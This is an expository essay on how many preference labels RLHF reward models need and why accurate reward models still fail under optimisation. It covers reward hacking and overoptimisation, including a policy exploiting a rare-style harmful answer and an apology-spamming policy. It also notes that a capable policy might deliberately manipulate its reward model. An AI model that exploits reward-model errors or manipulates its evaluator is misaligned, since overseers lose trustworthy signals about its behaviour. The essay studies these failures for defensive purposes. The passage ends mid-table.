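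The factor e^B may overstate how many labels are needed, because it appears in the upper bounds but not in the lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues. A team can also use fewer labels by not comparing the extremes directly. If it finds four responses of intermediate quality, it can measure a difference of 10 as five differences of 2, which takes about 90 times fewer labels for the same precision. If the team only needs to know which response is better, a handful of labels is enough.

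The size of a large reward difference matters when the policy has to take risks. Suppose a change to the policy would raise the average reward by 0.15, except that it also makes one response in a hundred dangerous. If a dangerous response is 10 worse than a normal one, the dangerous responses lower the average by 0.1, and the change is still worth making. If it is 20 worse, they lower the average by 0.2, and the change is a mistake. People would choose the safe response almost every time in either case, so direct comparisons hardly help distinguish the two.

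Real labellers make this harder. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the dangerous response wins about 5% of its comparisons through carelessness alone. Genuine upsets are thousands of times rarer, so to detect them a learner would need to know the rate of careless answers more precisely than one part in a thousand.

### The alignment dimension

The counts so far apply to classes of a particular form, such as finite lists, weighted sums or tables. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) looked for a measure that applies to any class, in the simple case where each response is either acceptable or not. Their learner receives m prompts, each with q responses from the reference policy, and people have marked all the acceptable ones. It then gets a new prompt with q new responses and has to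 pick an acceptable one. This resembles best-of-n, except that the learner may use any rule to pick.

Their measure, the alignment dimension, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. There are 2^D ways to pick one response from each of D pairs. The class *shatters* the pairs if, for every set of picks, it contains a reward that accepts all the picked responses and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the largest D for which the class shatters some set of D pairs.

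Here is a small class, for two posts that each have a short summary and a detailed one:

| Possible reward | Post 1, short | Post 1, detailed | Post 2, short | Post 2, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 2 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 3 | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 4 | reject | accept | reject | accept |

Each of the four ways to pick one summary per post has a matching reward, so the dimension is 2. Without reward 4, no reward accepts only the detailed summary for each post. The class then shatters either pair alone but not both together, so the dimension is 1. Shattering D pairs takes at least 2^D different rewards, so a finite class has a dimension of at most log₂ |R|. For the robot with k rooms, this bound is k.

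Now suppose that people always accept short summaries and only the detailed ones are in doubt. No reward accepts a detailed summary while rejecting the short one, so the dimension is 0, even with infinitely many posts. The learner needs no labels. It picks a short summary whenever there is one. If all the summaries are detailed, it picks any of them, because with enough draws at least one is almost certain to be acceptable. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn, is infinite here because nobody can predict which detailed summaries people would accept, so picking a good response can be much easier than learning the whole reward.

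Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some finite q and m can make the chance of a bad pick as small as desired, whichever reward in the class is the true one.

If the dimension is finite, the learner can use the labels to train a comparator, which predicts which of two responses is acceptable when only one is. It then runs a tournament among the q new responses and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the responses are unacceptable and the comparator gets every mixed pair right. An acceptable response beats all B unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable response can beat at most the other B − 1, so the winner is acceptable.

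If the dimension is infinite, an adversary can make any fixed number of labels insufficient, because it can use as many shattered pairs as it needs. It takes D pairs and tosses a coin for each to decide which response is acceptable. The class contains a matching reward for every outcome of the tosses. The m labelled prompts have q responses each, so they reveal at most mq of the tosses. If D is at least 4mq², there is at least a 75% chance that all q new responses come from pairs the learner has never seen. The learner can then only guess, and on average half its guesses are wrong. With 10,000 labelled prompts and 8 responses to each, 2.56 million pairs are enough.

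The theorem's upper and lower bounds are too far apart to show how many labels a practical task needs. Both grow in proportion to the dimension, but with 8 responses per prompt and a 5% target for bad picks, the upper bound is over 300,000 times the lower one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hanneke and colleagues leave the best possible number of labels as an open question.

They also make several strong assumptions:

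- Rewards are binary. This suits maths or code with an automatic checker better than it suits the quality of a summary.
- The true reward belongs to the class, and the marks on the labelled responses are always correct. Labels from real people are noisier.
- The reference policy gives an acceptable response with at least some constant probability on practically every prompt. If that probability is one in a million, the learner needs millions of draws per prompt.

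Extending the theory to ordinary comparisons with graded rewards is another open problem. The result is still useful because it shows that no amount of labelling can replace assumptions about what people might want.

### Errors that more labels leave in place

All these bounds describe estimation error, so they leave out any consistent bias among labellers, which remains however many labels a team collects. Suppose there are 10 features, and labellers' fondness for long answers distorts reward differences by 0.3 on average. With n labels, the squared error is then about 4 × 10/n + 0.3². Its square root, the total error, is 0.316 with 4,000 labels and 0.300 with 400,000, so collecting a hundred times as many labels removes only about a twentieth of the error. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the bias, because the held-out labels come from the same people.

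Something similar happens when the true reward isn't in the class, meaning that no weighted sum of the features can match it. For this case, Nika and colleagues derive a regret bound with the familiar √(d/n) term plus a constant that reflects how far the best weighted sum is from the truth. More labels don't reduce the constant. They also study direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that method's bound, the extra term is multiplied by β, so a team can in theory shrink it by lowering β as the dataset grows.

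The model of how people choose can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a common correction for differences between labellers, which multiplies the reward difference by each labeller's reliability. If the people who label coding prompts have a reliability of 2 and those who label medical prompts have a reliability of 0.5, a reward model fitted without this correction will learn a true difference of 1 as 2 in coding and 0.5 in medicine. With the same KL penalty everywhere, policy training will then give the same true improvement four times as much weight in coding as in medicine. More labels make these two estimates more precise but don't correct them.

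Wang and colleagues prove that if the shape of the choice curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with just two candidate curves. Suppose people prefer an ingenious answer to a plain one 60% of the time, and a plain answer to a botched one 95% of the time. The system can always give the plain answer, or it can attempt the ingenious one and botch it 15% of the time. The attempt is worthwhile if a botched answer loses less than about 5.7 times as much reward as an ingenious one gains, both compared with the plain answer. Under the Bradley-Terry curve, the loss is 7.3 times the gain, so the system should give the plain answer. A different curve could fit the same labels with a ratio of 5, and then the system should attempt the ingenious one.

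Comparisons can be less informative when people make no errors. Xu and colleagues describe one policy that earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest, and another that always earns 0.01. The risky policy earns ten times as much on average, but if people always pick the run with the higher reward, the safe policy wins 90% of the comparisons. Occasional errors on close comparisons would help here, because they would show that 0 and 0.01 are nearly the same. Xu and colleagues also show that perfectly accurate comparisons between runs can produce cycles, in which each of three policies usually loses to the next.

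Wang and colleagues point out that people's own preferences also sometimes form cycles, which no reward function can fit. They instead look for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that may choose at random and that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. Such a policy always exists. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time.

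## Why accuracy on labelled data does not guarantee a good policy

The label counts for weighted-sum rewards depend on good coverage, meaning that the labelled responses resemble those the policy will give. Policy training reduces coverage because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Complexity here means the number of possible situations and responses, because having more of them leaves more room for such errors.

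Optimisation changes a policy's responses to raise their scores from the reward model, so the reward model's accuracy on labelled responses may not carry over to the new ones. By contrast, a program that reads handwritten postcodes accurately on held-out envelopes will probably be accurate on next week's post, because people don't change their handwriting to suit the program. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model therefore has to be reliable on whatever responses the policy reaches during optimisation, including those that were rare or absent among the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies; the policy then apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

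### How poor coverage magnifies errors

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures coverage with a coefficient based on the chi-square divergence, χ², between the labelled data and the policy's output:

C = √(1 + χ²)

C is the root mean square, over the labelled data, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its share of that data. If the policy's output matches the labelled data, C is 1. The reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most C times its root-mean-square error on the labelled data.

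For example, suppose people label responses from the reference policy, and the optimised policy keeps only the best-scoring thousandth of them. The ratio is 1,000 for those responses and 0 for the rest, so C is √1,000, or about 32. A reward model with an error of 0.05 on the labelled data could have an error of 1.6 on the optimised policy's responses. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take 1,000 times as many labels, because error usually falls with the square root of the number of labels. The optimised policy is 6.9 nats from the reference policy, and each further nat of the same kind of selection multiplies the labels needed by about 2.7.

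This is an upper limit, which the reward model reaches only if all its errors fall in the top thousandth of responses, the ones the policy keeps. Overrated responses are more likely than others to be in that thousandth, so this case is more plausible than it may seem.

The coefficient also splits into a prompt factor and a response factor. The prompt factor is large if users ask for things that rarely came up during labelling, which can happen even if the policy hasn't changed.

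### When a small average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked what kind of labelled data would rule out a bad policy altogether. Lukas Fluri gives the formal definitions in a post about the paper. They concern the data distribution, which is how often each pair of a situation and a response appears in the labelled data. The distribution is *safe* if the first two of these conditions always imply the third:

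1. The reward model's average error on the labelled data, divided by the range of the true reward, is at most ε.
2. The policy is the best possible one according to the reward model, after subtracting any penalty.
3. The policy's regret is less than L, on a scale where the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

"Always" means for every possible reward model. The distribution is unsafe if a single reward model meets the first condition and leads to a bad policy, even if training would be very unlikely to produce that model.

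The first result is encouraging. If every situation-response pair has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. Every pair has some weight in the average, so an average error close to zero forces the error on each pair close to zero too. Without a penalty, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

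γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Range(R) is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, and range(J) is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies.

A task with one prompt and one response has no later steps, so γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal. If the rarest response makes up one millionth of the data and the allowed regret is 0.1, the error must be below 0.1/(1.41 × 1,000,000), or about 7 in 100 million.

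An example shows why the limit is so strict. Suppose that the rarest response is worse than the best one by a tenth of the reward range, and that the reward model overrates it by just over a tenth and gets everything else right. The policy will then always give this response and have a regret of 0.1, but the average error is only about 1 in 10 million because the response is so rare. The formula is therefore too strict by a factor of at most √2 in this case, and Fluri and colleagues prove that this bound holds in general.

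Error usually shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many labels. A reward model with ten features needed about 4,000 labels to reach an error of 0.1. If its rewards have a range of 1, reducing the error to 7 in 100 million at the same rate would take about 8 quadrillion labels.

This condition becomes harder to meet as tasks grow. With N possible situation-response pairs, the least likely pair has a probability of at most 1/N. Even if the labels cover all the pairs equally, doubling N halves the error allowed and quadruples the labels needed at this rate. No practical number of labels would meet the condition for the 10^225 possible texts of 48 tokens.

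The effect of a task's length depends on how many steps matter. If the best and worst policies differ by the full range at every step, range(J) grows enough to cancel the factor of 1 − γ. But if γ is 0.99 and only the first step matters, the error must be 100 times smaller than in a one-step task with the same smallest probability, because small errors on the later steps can add up to outweigh the first step.

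### When no data distribution is safe

In practice, a team trains the reward model until its error is reasonably low and then stops. So Fluri and colleagues also fixed the allowed error, ε, in advance and asked which data distributions would be safe. They found that a distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its responses together make up less than ε of the data.

The proof uses a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which all get the maximum reward. Its average error is below ε because it is wrong on less than ε of the data, and never by more than the full range of the reward. But the bad policy is the best one under this reward model.

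The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. People label many such requests, and the reward model learns to prefer refusals. However, a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the labelled data. The reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no effect on its measured error, and the policy may then learn to give them.

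Adding emoji answers to the data would fix this one case, but another style could cause the same problem. Every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies, each with a regret of at least L, and no two of them ever give the same response in the same situation. If ε is 1%, 100 such policies are enough, because their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. Ten languages combined with ten formats would give 100 styles.

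The example doesn't fit the theorem perfectly. The policies can't share any responses, so each would need its own style even for harmless requests, unless the analysis covers only dangerous ones. Regret is also an average, so harmful answers to rare requests raise it only slightly unless the harm is large.

Fluri and colleagues also found exact conditions for safety when optimising without a penalty, which are a set of linear inequalities. Writing these down requires knowing the true reward, so they are useful only for theory and toy problems.

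### How much the worst case matters

One objection is that real training doesn't produce the worst reward model that fits the data. A neural network that has learned to give bomb instructions low scores in English, French and Hindi will probably do the same in Portuguese. In his post, Lukas Fluri accepts that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures come from the mechanism in the paper. He calls the results "weak evidence" that basic alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

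He also argues that the problem remains for ordinary RLHF, citing a theorem that covers comparison labels and the KL penalty. But that theorem still allows any reward model with a small error, so it doesn't address the point about how networks generalise.

Random labelling errors are also less concentrated than the worst case assumes. If people label 1,000 responses equally often, the largest error is typically about four times the average. In the worst case, the whole error falls on one response and is 1,000 times the average. When the reward depends on only ten features, a wrong weight also affects many responses, so a large error on a rare response usually shows up on common ones, unless the rare response has a feature that the common ones lack. For both reasons, 8 quadrillion labels is far too high an estimate for the ten-feature example.

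Still, there is good evidence that labels leave much about a reward model undetermined. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

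When choosing the best of 16 responses, two of these reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. They also scored each other's choices significantly lower than their own, and the gap persisted in larger models. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Some disagreement is harmless, since two different summaries may be equally good. But the scores of the optimised responses clearly depend in part on the random seed, and held-out accuracy doesn't measure this dependence.

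A reward model that has learned the wrong rule can still produce a good policy, but not reliably. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model for a simple grid game closely matched the true reward in training, although it had learned a different rule. In a version of the game with a second goal, its scores were distorted but would still have produced a good policy. In another version, its scores would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, for a true reward of zero.

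### Reusing a reward model with a new policy

A reward model that has trained one good policy may fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by training a reward model and a policy together, as Christiano and colleagues did, but with simulated labels. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

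In one task, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run. They varied how much the first policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of labels the same. More training improved the first policy but made the new policy worse. They suggest that the well-trained policy ran well in nearly all the clips it supplied for labelling, so the reward model learned little about bad running or how to get from bad to good. A new policy needs that information because it starts out running badly.

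A second task shows the problem more clearly. An agent in a house with two rooms earns a reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy soon stayed there, so the labels hardly covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere in the inner room. The first policy never visited those places, so the error went undetected. Some of the new policies did visit them and earned almost no true reward.

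These are small experiments with simple rewards, and McKinney and colleagues didn't see the effect of extra practice in their grid tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) got better results when it repeated the test with reward functions that human feedback had corrected. New policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, the new glucose monitoring policy did worse when it trained for much longer than the policy used during the repairs. So a team can't assume that old labels will be enough for a new policy, or even for a longer run of the same training.

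### What a KL penalty repairs

The usual defence is the KL penalty. The best policy under it multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(score/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely relative to the others, and overrating it by 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that the true reward lost to a flawed reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β.

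The rarer a response is under the reference policy, the more the reward model has to overrate it before the trained policy gives it often. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million times and β is 0.1, the reward model has to overrate it by about 1.4, relative to typical responses of equal true reward, before the trained policy gives it half the time. For a response that occurs once in a trillion times, the figure is 2.8. The second response is a million times rarer, so even with twice the overrating it adds only 1/500,000 as much to the average error. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, even with the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that labels on the reference policy's responses are unsafe for RLHF if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

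A modest positive result also holds when the optimisation includes a penalty. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the optimised policy will have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best one under the penalised objective.

A KL penalty gives firmer protection if the reward model's scores can't exceed a fixed range. With a range of 1 and β at 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-million response can make up at most 2.2% of the policy's output. With a range of 3, the limit is a factor of about 10 trillion, which is too high to restrict that response. A larger β would help, but it would also limit how much the policy could favour rare responses that are very good.

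Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which may not be close to the labelled data, because the labelled responses often come from other models.

### Pessimism about what the labels don't cover

Another approach is to mark down responses that the labels say little about. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can succeed where the standard way of fitting a reward fails. Their example has four responses and two features that matter, which I will relabel as qualities of a summary:

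| Summary | Padded | States the outcome | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the labels compare summaries 1 and 2. With enough of these labels, the learner accurately estimates the value of stating the outcome, which is 0.1. The remaining label compares summaries 2 and 3 and is the only evidence about padding. People usually prefer the unpadded summary, but their choices are noisy, and they choose the padded one 27% of the time. When that happens, the standard fit gives padding a positive value, and the policy gives summary 1 instead of summary 4 and loses 1.0 in value.

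More comparisons of summaries 1 and 2 can't fix this, and the average regret stays at about 0.27. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the mistake either if nearly all the held-out comparisons are also between summaries 1 and 2.

The pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels. It scores each summary by its lowest value relative to a baseline summary under any of those weights. Suppose the baseline is summary 3. Padding could still be very bad, so summaries 1 and 2 get low scores. Summary 4 differs from the baseline only in stating the outcome, which the labels show to be good, so it scores highest even though nobody labelled it. Regret now falls towards zero as labels accumulate. The labels don't need to cover every good response, only the features that distinguish a good response from the baseline.

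Pessimism works well if the baseline is already acceptable, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common kind of response in the data, which in this example is summary 2. Summary 1 is a safe improvement on summary 2, while removing the padding is risky because only one label supports it. The method would therefore choose summary 1, which is nearly the worst.

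Searching through every reward consistent with the labels is impractical for a neural network. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect with less computation. The theoretical version of their algorithm trains the policy against an adversarial reward model, which has to fit the labels well but otherwise rates the policy's responses as low as it can relative to a baseline. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to direct preference optimisation plus a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline's responses. The baseline can be the responses that people preferred in the labelled data.

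Suppose three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only label shows that someone preferred a to b. Direct preference optimisation considers only the ratio between the probabilities of a and b, so giving b a probability of zero minimises its loss. The policy may still produce c half the time. A supervised loss rewards a high probability for a itself, which removes c. Changing β in direct preference optimisation wouldn't remove c, because β affects only how strongly each label pulls on the policy, not the direction.

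Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that their method's policy will do nearly as well as any policy that the labels cover, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. The guarantee is weak when the comparison is with a policy much better than anything in the labelled data, since the labels may cover that policy poorly. In their experiments, the added loss improved on plain direct preference optimisation in two series of chat models.

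### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models trained on the same labels disagree about optimised responses, a team can train several and combine their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last of these lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared pretraining, but they take more compute because each member needs its own pretrained model.

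Using an ensemble of five reward models instead of one also helped in the two-room house. McKinney and colleagues report that every new policy then did at least as well as the policy that had trained alongside the rewards. Each model wrongly gave high rewards in different parts of the outer room, and averaging their rewards smoothed out these errors.

Averaging reward models can't remove errors they share. By the formula for effective sample size, five models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such models is worth more than 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a large enough ensemble approaches the one that the true reward would produce, but only if the models' errors are unbiased.

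The models often share errors because they learn from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even their most varied ensembles let some reward hacking through. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error common to all the models causes no disagreement between them, so disagreement can't be used to detect it. The paper notes that such an error is harmless in one case, when every model overrates all the responses to a prompt by the same amount, because this doesn't change the choice between those responses.

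### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's current outputs. If the policy has started putting cat emojis in harmful answers, the next batch to be labelled will contain many such answers, and people can give them low ratings.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much this can help for direct preference optimisation with a fixed set of features. Let M measure how poorly the reference policy's responses cover the features that matter for the target policy, let R limit how far the target can be from the reference policy, and let ε be the allowed error in the policy's weights. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labels are:

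- about M/ε² if all the labels are on the reference policy's responses;
- the larger of R²/ε² and M × ln(R/ε) if people label each new policy's responses in turn.

With M at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the first approach needs 100,000 labels and the second about 3,900. The second needs fewer because its coverage improves between batches. The first batch needs roughly M labels whatever the method, and it produces an imperfect policy that is closer to the target. This policy's responses cover the target better, so each label in the next batch is more informative.

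The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. On Reddit summaries, five rounds of fresh labels kept improving the policy, while five passes over the first round's labels stopped helping early and then made the policy worse. But the fresh labelling also used five times as many labels. A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have caught the policy's mistakes. Kim and colleagues assume in their theory that the feedback is correct, and note that the policy will otherwise converge to whatever the source of the labels prefers.

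Fresh labels also correct overrated responses more reliably than underrated ones. The policy gives a response more often when the reward model overrates it, so people get to see it, but stops giving a response that the reward model underrates, and nobody may ever label that one again. Correcting overrated responses could still take many rounds, since in the worst case each round exposes only one of the hundred bad styles. Labels on answers to ordinary prompts also don't cover the unusual prompts that some users will write.

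Training can nearly eliminate good responses even when the rewards are exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a policy that starts out giving the second-best response twice as often as the best one, and worthless responses the rest of the time. As training removes the worthless responses, the second-best response becomes even more likely relative to the best one. The probability of the best response can become exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising. A labeller who saw only this policy's output would then almost never see the best response.

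As a partial solution, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to vary all the features. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on M but is proportional to d × R²/ε², where d is the number of features. The method requires knowing the features in advance, and people have to judge all the responses selected from the fixed set, including ones that no sensible policy would give.

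## How far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse

A reward model is least reliable far from the labelled responses, so a team has to limit how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. This limit, measured in KL divergence, is the divergence budget. If the budget is too small, the policy doesn't get the full benefit of the labels, and if it is too large, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. More labels should justify a larger budget, but it isn't obvious how much larger. For most of this section, a more complex task means one whose prompts have less in common, so that labels on one prompt are less informative about the others.

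It is expensive to use human judges to measure how far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse. Distinguishing a 53% preference for a policy's responses from an even split, at two standard errors, takes about 1,100 comparisons, and plotting how results change with optimisation takes dozens of such measurements. Most researchers have therefore used a gold reward model in place of people.

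### The rise and fall of the true reward

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

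One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score for the tornado was almost four times its score for the sponge, but the gold model scored the tornado much lower. Among 30,000, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model also misjudged, rating it slightly above the correct answer, the sponge.

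Single prompts are erratic like this, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is approximately

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the reference policy, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

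The gain from best-of-n peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain there is 1.25, and it falls to zero by 25 nats. The curve is quite flat around the peak. The gain is still 1.2 at 4 nats and at 9 nats, so stopping somewhat too early loses very little of the gain.

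For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, d² is about 20 nats. The exponential makes this peak hard to predict from a fitted curve. If the true b is 10% lower than the estimate, the peak is at 35 nats instead of 20. The same error for best-of-n moves the peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is good within this setup. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then collected data up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. They also checked that the reinforcement learning formula extrapolates from low to high divergence, but they had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose that formula.

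Larger proxy reward models raised the peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two policy sizes tested, it is hard to say whether this would hold for a much more capable policy. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold once a policy is capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

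Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses that are unlike the labelled ones. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would only slow the true reward's rise.

### Two thousand comparisons and after

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after training on 8,000, against 0.693 for a model that always predicts an even split. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and didn't improve the policy's true reward, so the limit was the number of new labels rather than the number of training steps.

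Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more labels, and larger ones generally improved faster. More labels also raised the true reward after optimisation and reduced the damage from over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple law for how these effects depend on the number of labels. The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with its logarithm, but much less regularly with the number of labels. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss can be optimised equally far before results get worse, whether that loss comes from a larger model or from more data.

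The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to this setup. Larger proxies didn't pass the threshold noticeably earlier than small ones, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) got useful training from comparisons on only 1,000 instructions, with a 70-million-parameter reward model.

### Direct preference methods

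In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

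With a loose constraint, many runs performed best after a quarter of the training labels and then got worse. At that point the models hadn't seen most of the labels even once, so the decline didn't come from memorising repeated data. The policy kept moving away from the reference policy as training went on, and the extra labels didn't make up for that. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest declined less, especially with IPO, where it showed little or no decline.

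The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but can't establish the exact shape of the curve.

A better fit to people's choices didn't reliably produce a better policy either. For a model of a given size, accuracy at ranking the responses in a comparison had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries. Correcting for length also didn't remove the decline.

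### A ceiling set by the number of labels

None of these curves gives the gain as a function of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the pool suitable, and the policy has to choose one of the suitable responses. People have compared M pairs from the pool without knowing which prompt will come up. The reference policy chooses with no knowledge of the rewards. If the new policy has a divergence budget of K nats, then

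average gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The share p measures how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. When p is 0.01, one in a hundred labelled responses is also a possible answer to the next prompt.

The formula combines two separate limits, one of which comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a new prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. Even if the labels gave the exact reward of every compared response, the policy could do no better than pick the best suitable one.

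So the limit is the expected size of the largest of about 2pM normal draws. Measure rewards from the average, and let Z be the largest of them, or zero if they are all negative. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t × reward) over the suitable labelled responses, because the largest reward is itself one of the terms. For a normal distribution each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). This gives

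average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t then gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The other limit comes from the divergence budget. A standard inequality relates the averages of any quantity f under two policies:

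average of f under the new policy ≤ KL divergence + log(average of e^f under the reference policy)

Let f be t times the reward, again measured from the average. The reference policy chooses blindly, so its average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), and the inequality becomes

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives the same expression as before with K in place of log(1 + 2pM), so the limit is σ × √(2K). As a check, a policy that keeps only the best thousandth of the reference policy's responses is 6.9 nats from the reference policy, which puts the limit at 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The policy's average reward is just below that, at about 3.4.

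Both limits always apply, so the smaller one sets the ceiling.

### What the ceiling implies for label counts

Suppose p is 0.01 and σ is 1. With 10,000 labels, log(1 + 200) is 5.3 and the ceiling is about 3.26. With a million labels the ceiling is about 4.45, so a hundred times as many labels raise it by little more than a third. Doubling it from 3.26 would take about 80 billion labels.

Turning the formula round gives the least divergence and the fewest labels that could produce a given gain:

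| Gain, in standard deviations | Divergence needed, in nats | Labels needed if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
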